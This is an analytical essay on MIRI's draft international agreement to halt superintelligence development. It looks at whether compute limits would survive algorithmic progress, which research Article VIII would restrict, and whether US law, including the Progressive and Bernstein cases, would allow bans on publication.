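MIRI's own evidence suggests that researchers can find many new methods without large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation the original research had used. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit on total operations equal to those used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow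 algorithmic progress dramatically.

A few innovations matter far more than the rest, so counting them is a crude measure. But the transformer, by far the most important in Gundlach and colleagues' results, also took little compute to discover. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in their paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the amount the agreement would let go unreported.

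Barnett's method probably underestimates how much computation research takes. He counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests on bigger models. Those tests can be decisive, because many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described. The computation behind an innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP of experiments, and chip limits would then hinder research much more. Barnett replies that researchers short of chips would adapt, for instance by stopping weak experiments earlier and looking for methods that suit small machines.

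*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion about hardware controls, citing DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier although its developer faced restrictions on chips. This is weaker evidence for MIRI than it seems, because DeepSeek had far more chips than the agreement would leave unmonitored, even though it had fewer than its American rivals. Sixteen H100s would need eight years to train DeepSeek's later R1 model.

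MIRI's best reply is that the halt it wants is long. Suppose that chip limits cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.2, well below every estimate in the table. One chip could still do the work of 16 after 15 years, and work that once required 1,000 chips would require only 16 after 23 years. A halt of several decades would therefore need research restrictions even if progress were very slow.

The case for restrictions is much weaker for a pause of two or three years. At Patel and Han's rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, and governments could allow for that by setting the limits cautiously at the start. Barnett's claim that restrictions become necessary after a few months would hold only if progress stayed near the high estimates when chips were scarce, and nobody has measured progress under those conditions.

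### Sudden jumps and new paradigms

A single invention can bring much faster progress than the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another invention of that size would let about two H100s do the work of 16. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about this because it could happen with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to see that the agreement was becoming unstable.

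A more recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Ho and a colleague found that early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as conventional models with ten times the pretraining computation, though they cost more to run. If running a permitted model for longer could make it dangerous, limits on training would not be enough. Barnett thinks making a model dangerous this way might require so much computation that only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

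Gundlach and colleagues' results make steady progress look less threatening and sudden jumps look more threatening. In their account, long periods of small refinements alternate with rare design changes that bring most of the gain. They also warn that such a new design may look modest in small experiments, which would make it harder for a lab with 16 chips to discover but also harder for a government reviewer to recognise in a draft paper.

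The worry about alternatives to deep learning has the least evidence. Scher and colleagues say that other paradigms would probably need far less computation, but they give no evidence for this and no estimate of how likely any of them is to succeed. Barnett calls the possibility speculative. The November agreement would at first cover research related to machine learning and expand to other paradigms if they seemed likely to lead to ASI, which would require someone to notice the promising ones early.

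### Lowering the limits every year

Governments could also let scientists keep working and publishing as they do now, and lower the limits as methods improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed this two years before MIRI's agreement. The draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the ban, because dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time".

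MIRI's agreement would also let states change the limits, so the disagreement is about whether lowering them would be enough. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a related proposal for an international AI consortium, concedes that a threshold based on computation may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper.

To cancel out a threefold yearly gain, states would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and to 10^22 after a little over four. The chip limit would fall from 16 H100s to five, then to fewer than two, and in the third year to less than one. The first cuts would affect university labs and small companies, and later ones would affect anyone with a powerful graphics card. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller machines, which are harder to find.

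The yearly meeting would also have to decide how far to lower the limits, and estimates of g range from 1.57 to about 60. If the delegates chose too low a figure, the limits could still allow dangerous training, and if they chose one too high, they would ban harmless work. An advance like the transformer could make the limits obsolete months before the next meeting.

Distributed training over many small, legal clusters would further weaken the limits. In response, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or lowering the chip limit again. He notes that AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on making such training efficient.

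Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable even if they could. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. Monitoring them would be a serious intrusion, but it would affect far fewer people than monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

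## Which research would be restricted

Article VIII of the November agreement defines what those specialists would have to stop doing, or do only under supervision. States would restrict research only if it "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". The rule applies to machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and to every other approach to AI. Scher and colleagues list four kinds of Restricted Research:

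- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing resources needed
- distributed training methods that would make it possible to develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed specifically to evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
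- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Progress in chips, like better methods and distributed training, would weaken the limits on hardware. New manufacturing techniques might let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors watch. More efficient chips do the same work with less electricity, which makes a secret data centre harder to find.

The agreement permits and encourages research on specific applications, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

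### Controlled and Banned Research

The CTB's Research Controls division would classify all Restricted Research as either Controlled or Banned. Controlled Research could continue, but the state where it takes place would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. States could not conduct Banned Research and would have to prevent everyone under their jurisdiction from conducting it. Each state would set the penalties in its own law.

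States would also promise not to "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research. Prohibited acts would include publishing, teaching, funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, facilitating collaboration, and providing controlled tools or chips. The list is long because a project can cross borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for stopping its part of the work.

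The publication ban covers only Banned Research. Researchers on a Controlled project could apparently still publish their results, because Article VIII requires only monitoring and review. Scher and colleagues don't say whether the review must come before publication or what happens if the reviewers object, although the division could reclassify the work as Banned. They also give no criteria for telling Controlled from Banned Research and no example of either.

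That leaves the scope of the publication limit almost entirely open. If the division banned most Restricted Research, scientists could publish hardly anything about better training methods. If it classified most of this research as Controlled, they could keep publishing under supervision, and the methods would continue to spread. Scher and colleagues seem to want the wider ban. They write in their commentary on the article that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable or more efficient to train.

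### How the November text narrowed the website's draft

*Article VIII* of the treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has nearly the same rules for classifying and sharing research, but it covers much more of it:

| Subject | Website's draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in capability, or in the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use | A significant gain in capability toward superintelligence, or a dramatic reduction in resources |
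| Distributed training | All methods, plus any training method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities, or that developers design to evade the FLOP limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward ASI |
| Chip manufacture and design | Any advance | Any advance |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt unless they advance general capabilities |

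The website's draft would restrict all AI research that does not use machine learning, whatever its likely effect. That includes "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in which programmers write out the rules a system follows. Academics working on logic programs that nobody expects to lead to ASI would therefore be doing Restricted Research. The draft also defines AI very broadly. Scher and colleagues reuse the definition and admit that it may be too broad, since it could be read to cover spellcheckers. Their own agreement might one day restrict approaches including GOFAI, brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the connections in a brain.

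The November agreement's narrower wording would allow a lot of ordinary research. Under the website's draft, a student who found a way to adapt a small model on a gaming computer would be doing Restricted Research, because the method suits consumer hardware. The student could probably continue under the November agreement, unless the method would help someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities. States would also find a narrower ban easier to accept.

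But the November agreement requires harder judgements than the website's draft. Under the draft, officials need to know only whether a method improves efficiency, which experiments can show. Under the November agreement, they must decide whether the improvement is "dramatic", or whether a gain in ability leads "toward superintelligent performance", and neither phrase is defined by a number. Scher and colleagues defend the FLOP limits by pointing out that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language, but Article VIII consists almost entirely of such language.

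They did not narrow the rules on chips. Companies could keep making existing chips under monitoring, but any better design would be Restricted Research. Some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues note, so an engineer working only on phones could easily make an advance that also applies to AI. MIRI's hope that the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI is hardest to believe for chips. MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how to check compliance, is more tentative and includes chip design only as a potential target.

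### Who would draw the line

Every member state would send a representative to the Research Controls division. The division would interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers, and change both the definition of Restricted Research and the boundary between Controlled and Banned. Scher and colleagues do not say how the representatives would reach decisions.

The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have the final say. It would appoint the CTB's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person at any time. Either country could veto any CTB decision.

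The Director-General could change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This suits publication well, because a paper can't be recalled once it is out, but a researcher can still release it after a month's delay. However, the Director-General would have to learn of the paper in time. Article VIII gives the division access only to Controlled Research, so work that nobody had yet classified could appear online before any official knew of it.

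A country could also use its veto to protect its own interests. If Chinese researchers were ahead in some new approach, China could let an emergency ban on it expire. The United States could do the same, and either could block relaxing restrictions if that would mainly help the other. Whether either government would take that risk would depend on how strongly it still believed in the danger.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would give no country a veto. The 15 members of its council would have 24 hours to seek consensus on a proposed change, and would then decide by majority. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to close a field of research worldwide. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that six other states could outvote it on AI.

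The November agreement also appears to have a drafting mistake. Article VIII allows the CTB to change the categories by the process in Article III. But Article III lists the articles whose definitions the Director-General may propose to change, and Article VIII is not on that list, though it is in the website's draft of the list. A state that opposed a wider ban could argue that the CTB has only its 30-day emergency power.

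### Six test cases

Neither draft rules on individual pieces of research, so the answers in these cases depend on the wording alone.

An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to adjust the model's weights after each step. Suppose a researcher invents one that reduces the computation needed for training by 20%. The website's draft clearly covers it, because Article II lists optimisers among the "methods used to create frontier models" and any gain in efficiency is enough. The November agreement would cover it only if the reduction were dramatic, and few people would call 20% dramatic.

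If the savings multiply, however, five such inventions reduce the computation needed to 0.8^5, or about a third, of the original amount. That equals a full year of progress at the threefold rate MIRI cites as a reason to restrict research. Read literally, the November article would allow much of the steady progress it is meant to stop. The division could judge a series of papers together, but a researcher with a modest result could not know in advance whether hers would push the total over the threshold. Even if she could publish, developers could not use her optimiser in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until the CTB added it to the AI Technique Whitelist, its list of approved methods.

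Whether a faster attention kernel reduces "computational resources" depends on whether the division counts FLOP or hours of chip time. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each word of a text to the others, and a kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on a chip. A faster kernel typically gives the same answer with about the same number of operations, but takes less time because the chip spends less of it waiting for data.

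MIRI's calculation for 16 H100s assumes that they run at half their maximum speed, so even perfect kernels could only make them twice as fast. The chips would then reach 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two. An official might not call that dramatic, although it would halve the delay that the chip limit provides.

The kernel example also shows a conflict over inference. Both drafts define the methods used to create frontier models to exclude any method that does not change a trained model's parameters, or weights. Article VIII of the November agreement doesn't use this defined term, but its phrase "methods for training" has much the same effect. Either draft would therefore allow a kernel that only made finished models run faster. Yet in their commentary, Scher and colleagues include advances in inference algorithms among the research the ban must cover. Since one kernel can often speed up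 both training and inference, its inventor could present it as an inference tool.

A team that used existing methods to train a model to find tumours on medical scans could continue under either draft. The November agreement explicitly permits medical diagnostics. The website's draft has no such exemption, but it would still allow the work because the team would not have improved any method.

The case is harder if the team has only a few hundred scans and invents a way to learn more from each one, because that method might work just as well for language models. Scher and colleagues expect that much more data-efficient algorithms are possible, since people learn from far less data than current models do. The division might let the team publish its clinical results without the method behind them. Scientific discovery, another permitted application, is so broad that a company could describe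 a general research assistant that way, including one that does AI research. The division would have to rely on the condition about general cognitive capabilities to stop the company.

Suppose interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, discover that a group of weights does nothing useful for the first half of training. Developers could leave those weights out until the second half and save a third of the computation. Both drafts would allow the study, but they might restrict the finding. MIRI has anticipated inadvertent discoveries like this, and Article IX would have states set up secure channels for reporting them. It is less clear what the researchers could publish afterwards, because a competent engineer who read about the idle weights would know what to try even if the paper left out the saving.

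Alignment methods can also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method, which AI companies now use to make chatbots helpful. If someone invented a successor during a halt, the website's draft would probably cover it, since its definition includes post-training and reinforcement learning algorithms. Under the November agreement, officials would have to decide whether following instructions better is a significant step toward superintelligence. The inventor could argue that the model has learned no new skills, and a critic could answer that it now completes tasks it used to fail.

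Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. Both drafts allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but only to the training limits in Article IV.

Both drafts would let anyone publish prompting techniques, which are better ways of wording instructions to a finished model, because they don't change the model's weights. A practical argument for allowing this is that everyone with access to a chatbot can experiment with prompts, so a ban would affect millions of people. But such techniques can matter a great deal. For example, users could get better answers from earlier models by asking them to reason step by step, and developers later trained models to do this without being asked.

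The same prompt could also become part of a restricted method if a developer used it to generate text for training another model. Both drafts list data generation and data curation among the methods used to create frontier models. Curation matters if most algorithmic progress comes from better data, but neither draft makes clear whether releasing a better data set would count as sharing a method.

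### Papers already published

Neither draft addresses research that is already public. Their restrictions on training methods apply to "improvements", which suggests new work. The CTB could also hardly approve methods for monitored training runs if teaching them were banned, so a textbook chapter on transformers should be allowed.

Papers on distributed training are less safe from restriction, because the drafts restrict the methods themselves and do not mention improvements. If the division classified an already published method as Banned, a professor who assigned the paper might be teaching Banned Research, and an online archive that kept the paper available might be hosting it.

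Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments cannot stop people from using model weights that developers have already released. They could treat papers the same way by exempting everything that was public when the agreement took effect. Even then, someone might get a dramatic improvement by combining two old papers or trying a neglected idea on a larger model. That result would be Restricted Research, although the earlier work it drew on would be exempt.

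### Safety research and capabilities research

Critics can object that nobody can separate capabilities research from safety or application research in advance. The work on tumour scans and on idle weights would begin as permitted research, and its effect on capabilities would become clear only with the results. Small experiments can also mislead, as Gundlach and colleagues' results for the transformer suggest. Officials could test a new method in monitored runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, but not at the larger scales that worry MIRI most.

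Scher and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They limit FLOP because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, yet Article VIII requires officials to predict what a new method would do for models that nobody has trained. In his talk on the earlier treaty, Scher also acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

MIRI replies that the restriction can be relatively narrow outside AI even if it must be somewhat broad within the field. Officials would not need to separate safety research from capabilities research precisely, because they could restrict doubtful cases. This answer is reasonable for most applications, since a hospital can usually work with existing methods and an official can check whether a project changes how developers train general-purpose models.

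That answer works poorly for alignment research, which takes place almost entirely within AI. MIRI wants the halt to last until alignment researchers have a record of solving their problems, and some of their solutions will probably be new training methods. If the division restricted research on training methods broadly, it would slow the work that could end the halt. If it exempted everything with a safety purpose, companies would have a strong incentive to describe capabilities research as safety research. The obvious compromise would be to classify the work as Controlled, since alignment researchers could then continue under supervision. But the division would need a rule for releasing Controlled results, and Article VIII doesn't contain one.

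MIRI's follow-up work has not settled which research would be restricted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* uses the November agreement as its framework but remains "agnostic" about where the boundaries should lie. That is defensible in early work on verification, but how hard compliance is to check depends heavily on which research is restricted.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, and that international cooperation on safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. Someone would still have to decide which projects count as safety research. But a funder's mistake might only waste a grant, while a mistake under a ban could make a harmless scientist a lawbreaker or allow a dangerous method to be published. Funding safety research would not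 satisfy MIRI, however, because it would not stop companies from pursuing ASI.

### Bans defined by outcome

Both drafts define ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The November agreement restricts training research according to how far it would advance toward that outcome. The legal criticism is that a regulator can prove an outcome only after it has happened, which would be too late. Until then, a company can argue that its work leads to a different outcome, and a court has little evidence to settle the question. Researchers who want to obey the law also cannot tell which work is restricted. The website's draft has less of this problem because it restricts any improvement.

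Scher and colleagues also considered defining restricted research by its purpose. An existing treaty bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but they judge such language too weak for ASI because someone could build it by accident. They therefore extend their ban to activities that "materially advance toward ASI". This covers accidents, but officials have to forecast whether an activity would do so.

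The FLOP limits work better as law because it is clear whether a training run exceeds 10^24 FLOP. But a clear rule can still fail to achieve its purpose. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), discusses this problem as misspecification, a term from technical AI safety for a stated goal that doesn't match what the designer wants. It examines "frontier AI" and "compute thresholds" as examples of the proxy terms that regulators use. MIRI's FLOP limits have this weakness because they do not stop the development of better methods.

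A more concrete version of Article VIII could define restricted research by subject. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, covered "all data concerning" the manufacture of atomic weapons and then let a commission release what was safe. Under a similar rule for AI, researchers would know which subjects were restricted, but the rule would cover a lot of harmless work.

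States could instead require every project to declare one narrow task, and ban any method that worked equally well in another field. That would restrict the team with too few scans, whose method is useful because it is general. States could also set a numerical test, such as banning any method that reduces the computation needed for a fixed benchmark score by more than 30%. Officials could measure that reduction, but only after someone had done the research. A detailed public list of banned topics would give researchers the clearest notice, but it would also show developers outside the agreement which ideas governments consider most promising.

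## How national law could stop publication

The November agreement would bind states, not individual researchers. If a researcher published Banned Research, her government would break the agreement by failing to stop her. Each state would therefore need a statute that makes such publication illegal, an agency to apply it, and penalties, all of which Article IX, paragraph 1, covers. The agency would stay in touch with researchers who work near the restricted areas and tell them where the boundaries lie. It would also impose the penalties and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. The version of Article IX on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls for a statute, an agency and penalties, in almost the same words.

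Governments have turned treaties into national law before. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which applied that treaty to American companies, and Congress's changes to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The process can be slow. Congress passed the 1998 act about a year and a half after the chemical weapons treaty took effect in April 1997. Article IX sets no deadline for national statutes, although states would have only 120 days to register their chips.

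Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of research. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so measures that put dangerous work outside accepted norms would probably have a large effect. Papers and grants are also easier to observe than experiments on a private computer. Under American law, however, the government has wide freedom to decide what research it funds but very little power to stop a private person from publishing.

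### One paper under the draft agreement

Suppose the agreement is in force and a researcher at an American university invents a method that halves the computation needed for training. This equals about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold yearly rate MIRI cites. She has written a paper with a colleague in Canada and wants to submit it to a conference.

The researcher would first ask whether the method is Restricted Research. She might write to either the CTB's Research Controls division or the national agency, since both would explain the categories. The draft does not specify who must reply, how soon, or whether she may keep working while she waits. If she had a conference deadline, a slow answer would keep her from publishing there, just as a refusal would. The draft does set deadlines for governments. A state that receives a complaint from another state must acknowledge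 it within 36 hours and respond within five days.

If the division decided that a halving was not "dramatic", she could publish. If it classified the method as Controlled, she could continue under supervision, though the draft does not make clear whether she could publish. If it classified the method as Banned, she would have to stop, and Canada would have to make her co-author stop too.

A researcher would have no formal appeal against a ruling, because only states can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. She could ask the division to change a category, but the officials who had ruled against her would decide on the request, and the draft does not require them to give reasons. An American court might not help much either if the ruling came directly from an international body. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the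 parties to the Montreal Protocol were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would probably have to let an American agency adopt each classification as its own rule, which would take longer but would give the researcher a decision to challenge in court.

If she had found the method by accident, she would use the secure reporting system. The agency would contain the discovery and send her report to the division. Scher and colleagues mention two possible models, the Energy Department's system for reporting incidents and the government's instructions for "spillage", when classified information gets onto a system not approved for it. They do not say what would happen to her notes and code, or to the students who heard about the method at a group meeting. They also do not promise immunity to people who report themselves, so she might decide it was safer to say nothing. The agreement's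 whistleblower protections are for people who report violations, and it is unclear whether they would cover a scientist who reports her own discovery.

Reporting a dangerous method would also spread it, because Article X requires the CTB to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Sharing helps each side trust the other, but it would also give the method to the two governments best able to use it if the agreement collapsed. Congress would have to authorise these transfers, since American export controls might otherwise forbid them.

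Suppose a researcher uploads a paper, without asking anyone first, to a preprint server, an online archive where researchers release papers before peer review. Neither Article VIII nor Article IX mentions preprint servers, journals or conferences. The ban on hosting might make the server's operator responsible for a paper that no official had seen. The operator could screen submissions, but its staff would need a list of banned methods, which would also be sensitive. Conferences have a similar problem because organisers send each submission to several volunteer reviewers, often in different countries. Read literally, the ban on sharing would apply as soon as the first reviewer received the paper. A workable statute would have to specify who must check a paper, and when.

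Penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues think they "may need to be severe" and cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also mention treason as a harsher approach to disclosure, though they say it may not apply directly. In a footnote, they suggest that states consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build ASI. They say much less about an author who honestly misjudges whether her research is restricted. The draft does not specify whether the offence requires intent or whether her university would also be liable. Each state would set its own penalties, so one co-author could go to prison and another, in a different country, could be fined for the same paper.

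The penalties clause also seems to contain a mistake. It requires states to punish people for conducting Restricted Research, which includes the Controlled Research that Article VIII allows. A legislature that copied this wording would criminalize that supervised research too.

### American laws that already restrict information

Scher and colleagues name four American laws or sets of rules as precedents or possible tools, but none would currently stop the paper on halving computation.

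| Law | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it reach a privately funded AI paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Anyone, including private citizens | No, because the subject is not nuclear |
| Deemed-export rule | Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States | Whoever shares it | Not if the author publishes it openly |
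| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Exporting items or technical data on the US Munitions List | Whoever exports it | Only if the government lists the method, and then with exceptions for public information |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that could harm national security | The inventor and others who know of the order | Only if the inventor seeks a patent |

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to what MIRI wants. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the act covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it. It stays restricted until the government finds that it can be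 published "without undue risk", a test from the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. The law applies even to private citizens who have never worked for the government, although Scher and colleagues note that whether this is constitutional is unresolved.

Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would need a different test of harm. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosure by someone with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. MIRI fears that ASI would kill everyone, and no foreign nation would gain from that. A paper on training might also do no harm until someone combined it with several other discoveries.

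Under the deemed-export rule, an American professor may need a licence to explain a controlled technology to a foreign doctoral student in her own laboratory. The Commerce Department enforces the rule and keeps the list of controlled technologies. The State Department administers ITAR, which covers military technology. Before 1996, the government used ITAR to restrict encryption software as a munition.

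The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to publish, disclose or use an invention, even one made entirely with private money. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. But the process begins when someone applies for a patent, so the researcher with the halving method could avoid it by not applying.

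### The exclusion for published and fundamental research

The Commerce Department could add training methods to its export control list without a new act of Congress, but its rules generally do not cover technology that an author has made available to the public without restrictions. They also exclude unpublished results of fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. This exclusion applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

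Authors can also generally send a manuscript to foreign reviewers if they intend the work to become public on acceptance. This rule protects companies as well as universities, as long as their researchers are free to publish. ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research is narrower and covers only accredited American universities, but ITAR also exempts information already in the public domain.

Export law therefore applies mainly to information that people keep private, while MIRI's proposal targets information they want to release. A government that used export controls to restrict publication would have to stop applying the exclusion to certain AI methods. If a university accepted government approval as a condition of publishing, its work might no longer count as fundamental research, and it might need licences for the foreign students in the laboratory even while the paper was under review.

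The government once made such an exception for encryption. Under rules the Commerce Department adopted in 1996, an author could export encryption code printed in a book but needed a licence to put the same code on the internet. Of the two court cases that matter most for MIRI's proposal, one arose from encryption controls like these and the other concerned the hydrogen bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb article

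The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. An international agreement would not change this, since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) established that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left room for narrow exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

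In February 1979, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials concluded that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Warren, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), barred publication of the restricted parts while the case continued. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

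The magazine argued that Morland had used information available to any diligent reader. Warren accepted that parts of the article had appeared before, but he found that it also contained vital concepts that were not public. He gave weight to the skill of choosing and combining the scattered pieces. He did not think anyone could build a bomb from the article, because that takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it was enough that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner.

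The judge's main argument was that wrongly allowing the article would be worse than wrongly stopping it. Wrongly stopping it would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could correct. He called this a "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

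MIRI could use almost every step of this reasoning. It too argues that publishing better methods saves other developers time, and that one possible mistake is irreversible. But Warren was dealing with an existing weapon whose effects nobody disputed. Congress had also passed a statute on that exact subject, which Warren called the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case. The magazine could have made its political argument without the technical passages, but little would remain of the paper on halving computation if officials removed the method, which is its main contribution.

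The case also settled less than its fame suggests. Warren issued a preliminary injunction, so he had to decide only whether the government was likely to win and what harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The government dropped the case as moot after a newspaper printed similar information, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on the merits (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive published the article as its cover story that November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. Lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. No higher court used the case to decide whether the government may censor "born secret" information that a private citizen has worked out alone.

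### The encryption case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a scientific paper, in source code and in plain English instructions for the code, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export it, and in February 1995 he sued. During the lawsuit, the department conceded that the paper did not need a licence, so the dispute became mainly about the code.

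Bernstein won three rulings in the trial court, all from Judge Marilyn Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 1996 she held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled that the ITAR licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked adequate procedural safeguards. By then the government had moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new rules.

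On 6 May 1999, a three-judge appeal panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had unlimited discretion over licences and that applicants had no right to a prompt decision or to court review. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* quotes a reservation from one judge in the majority. He accepted that programmers use source code to communicate, but agreed with the dissenting judge that code also controls computers, and he thought the First Amendment did not protect that function.

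The government asked for a rehearing. In the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), officials complained that the panel had also refused to separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. Bernstein's lawyers replied in Cohn, Tien and colleagues' *Appellee's Response to Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* that publishing source code is expressive activity. On 30 September, Chief Judge Hug announced that a larger group of judges would rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

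That rehearing never took place. In January 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules for publicly available encryption code, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she ruled for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury a court could address.

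The only appellate opinion in Bernstein's favour has no legal force, so *Bernstein* did not settle that the government cannot restrict code, although people often cite it as if it did. A better precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But that court did not decide whether the encryption rules were unconstitutional, and it accepted that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

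A government could more easily defend a ban on releasing working code for the halving method than a ban on describing the method in English. But a competent engineer could write the code from a good description, so a ban on code alone would delay others only briefly.

### Whether a publication ban could survive in court

A government lawyer would probably argue first that a scientist who has to wait for permission loses time and credit, while a mistake about ASI could, if MIRI is right, kill everyone. The lawyer could add that Congress had passed a specific statute and that most of the world had joined an agreement on the same danger. Such an agreement would weaken the usual argument that censorship is pointless because foreigners will publish anyway. Courts often defer to the government's predictions about national security, as the Supreme Court did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*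 (2010), when it let the government ban training and advice for terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

The statute could also avoid the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*. It could name particular techniques, require the government to answer within a few days, and make it prove the danger in court if it wanted to block a paper for longer. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Researchers could still publish their views on AI policy and perhaps the results their methods achieved.

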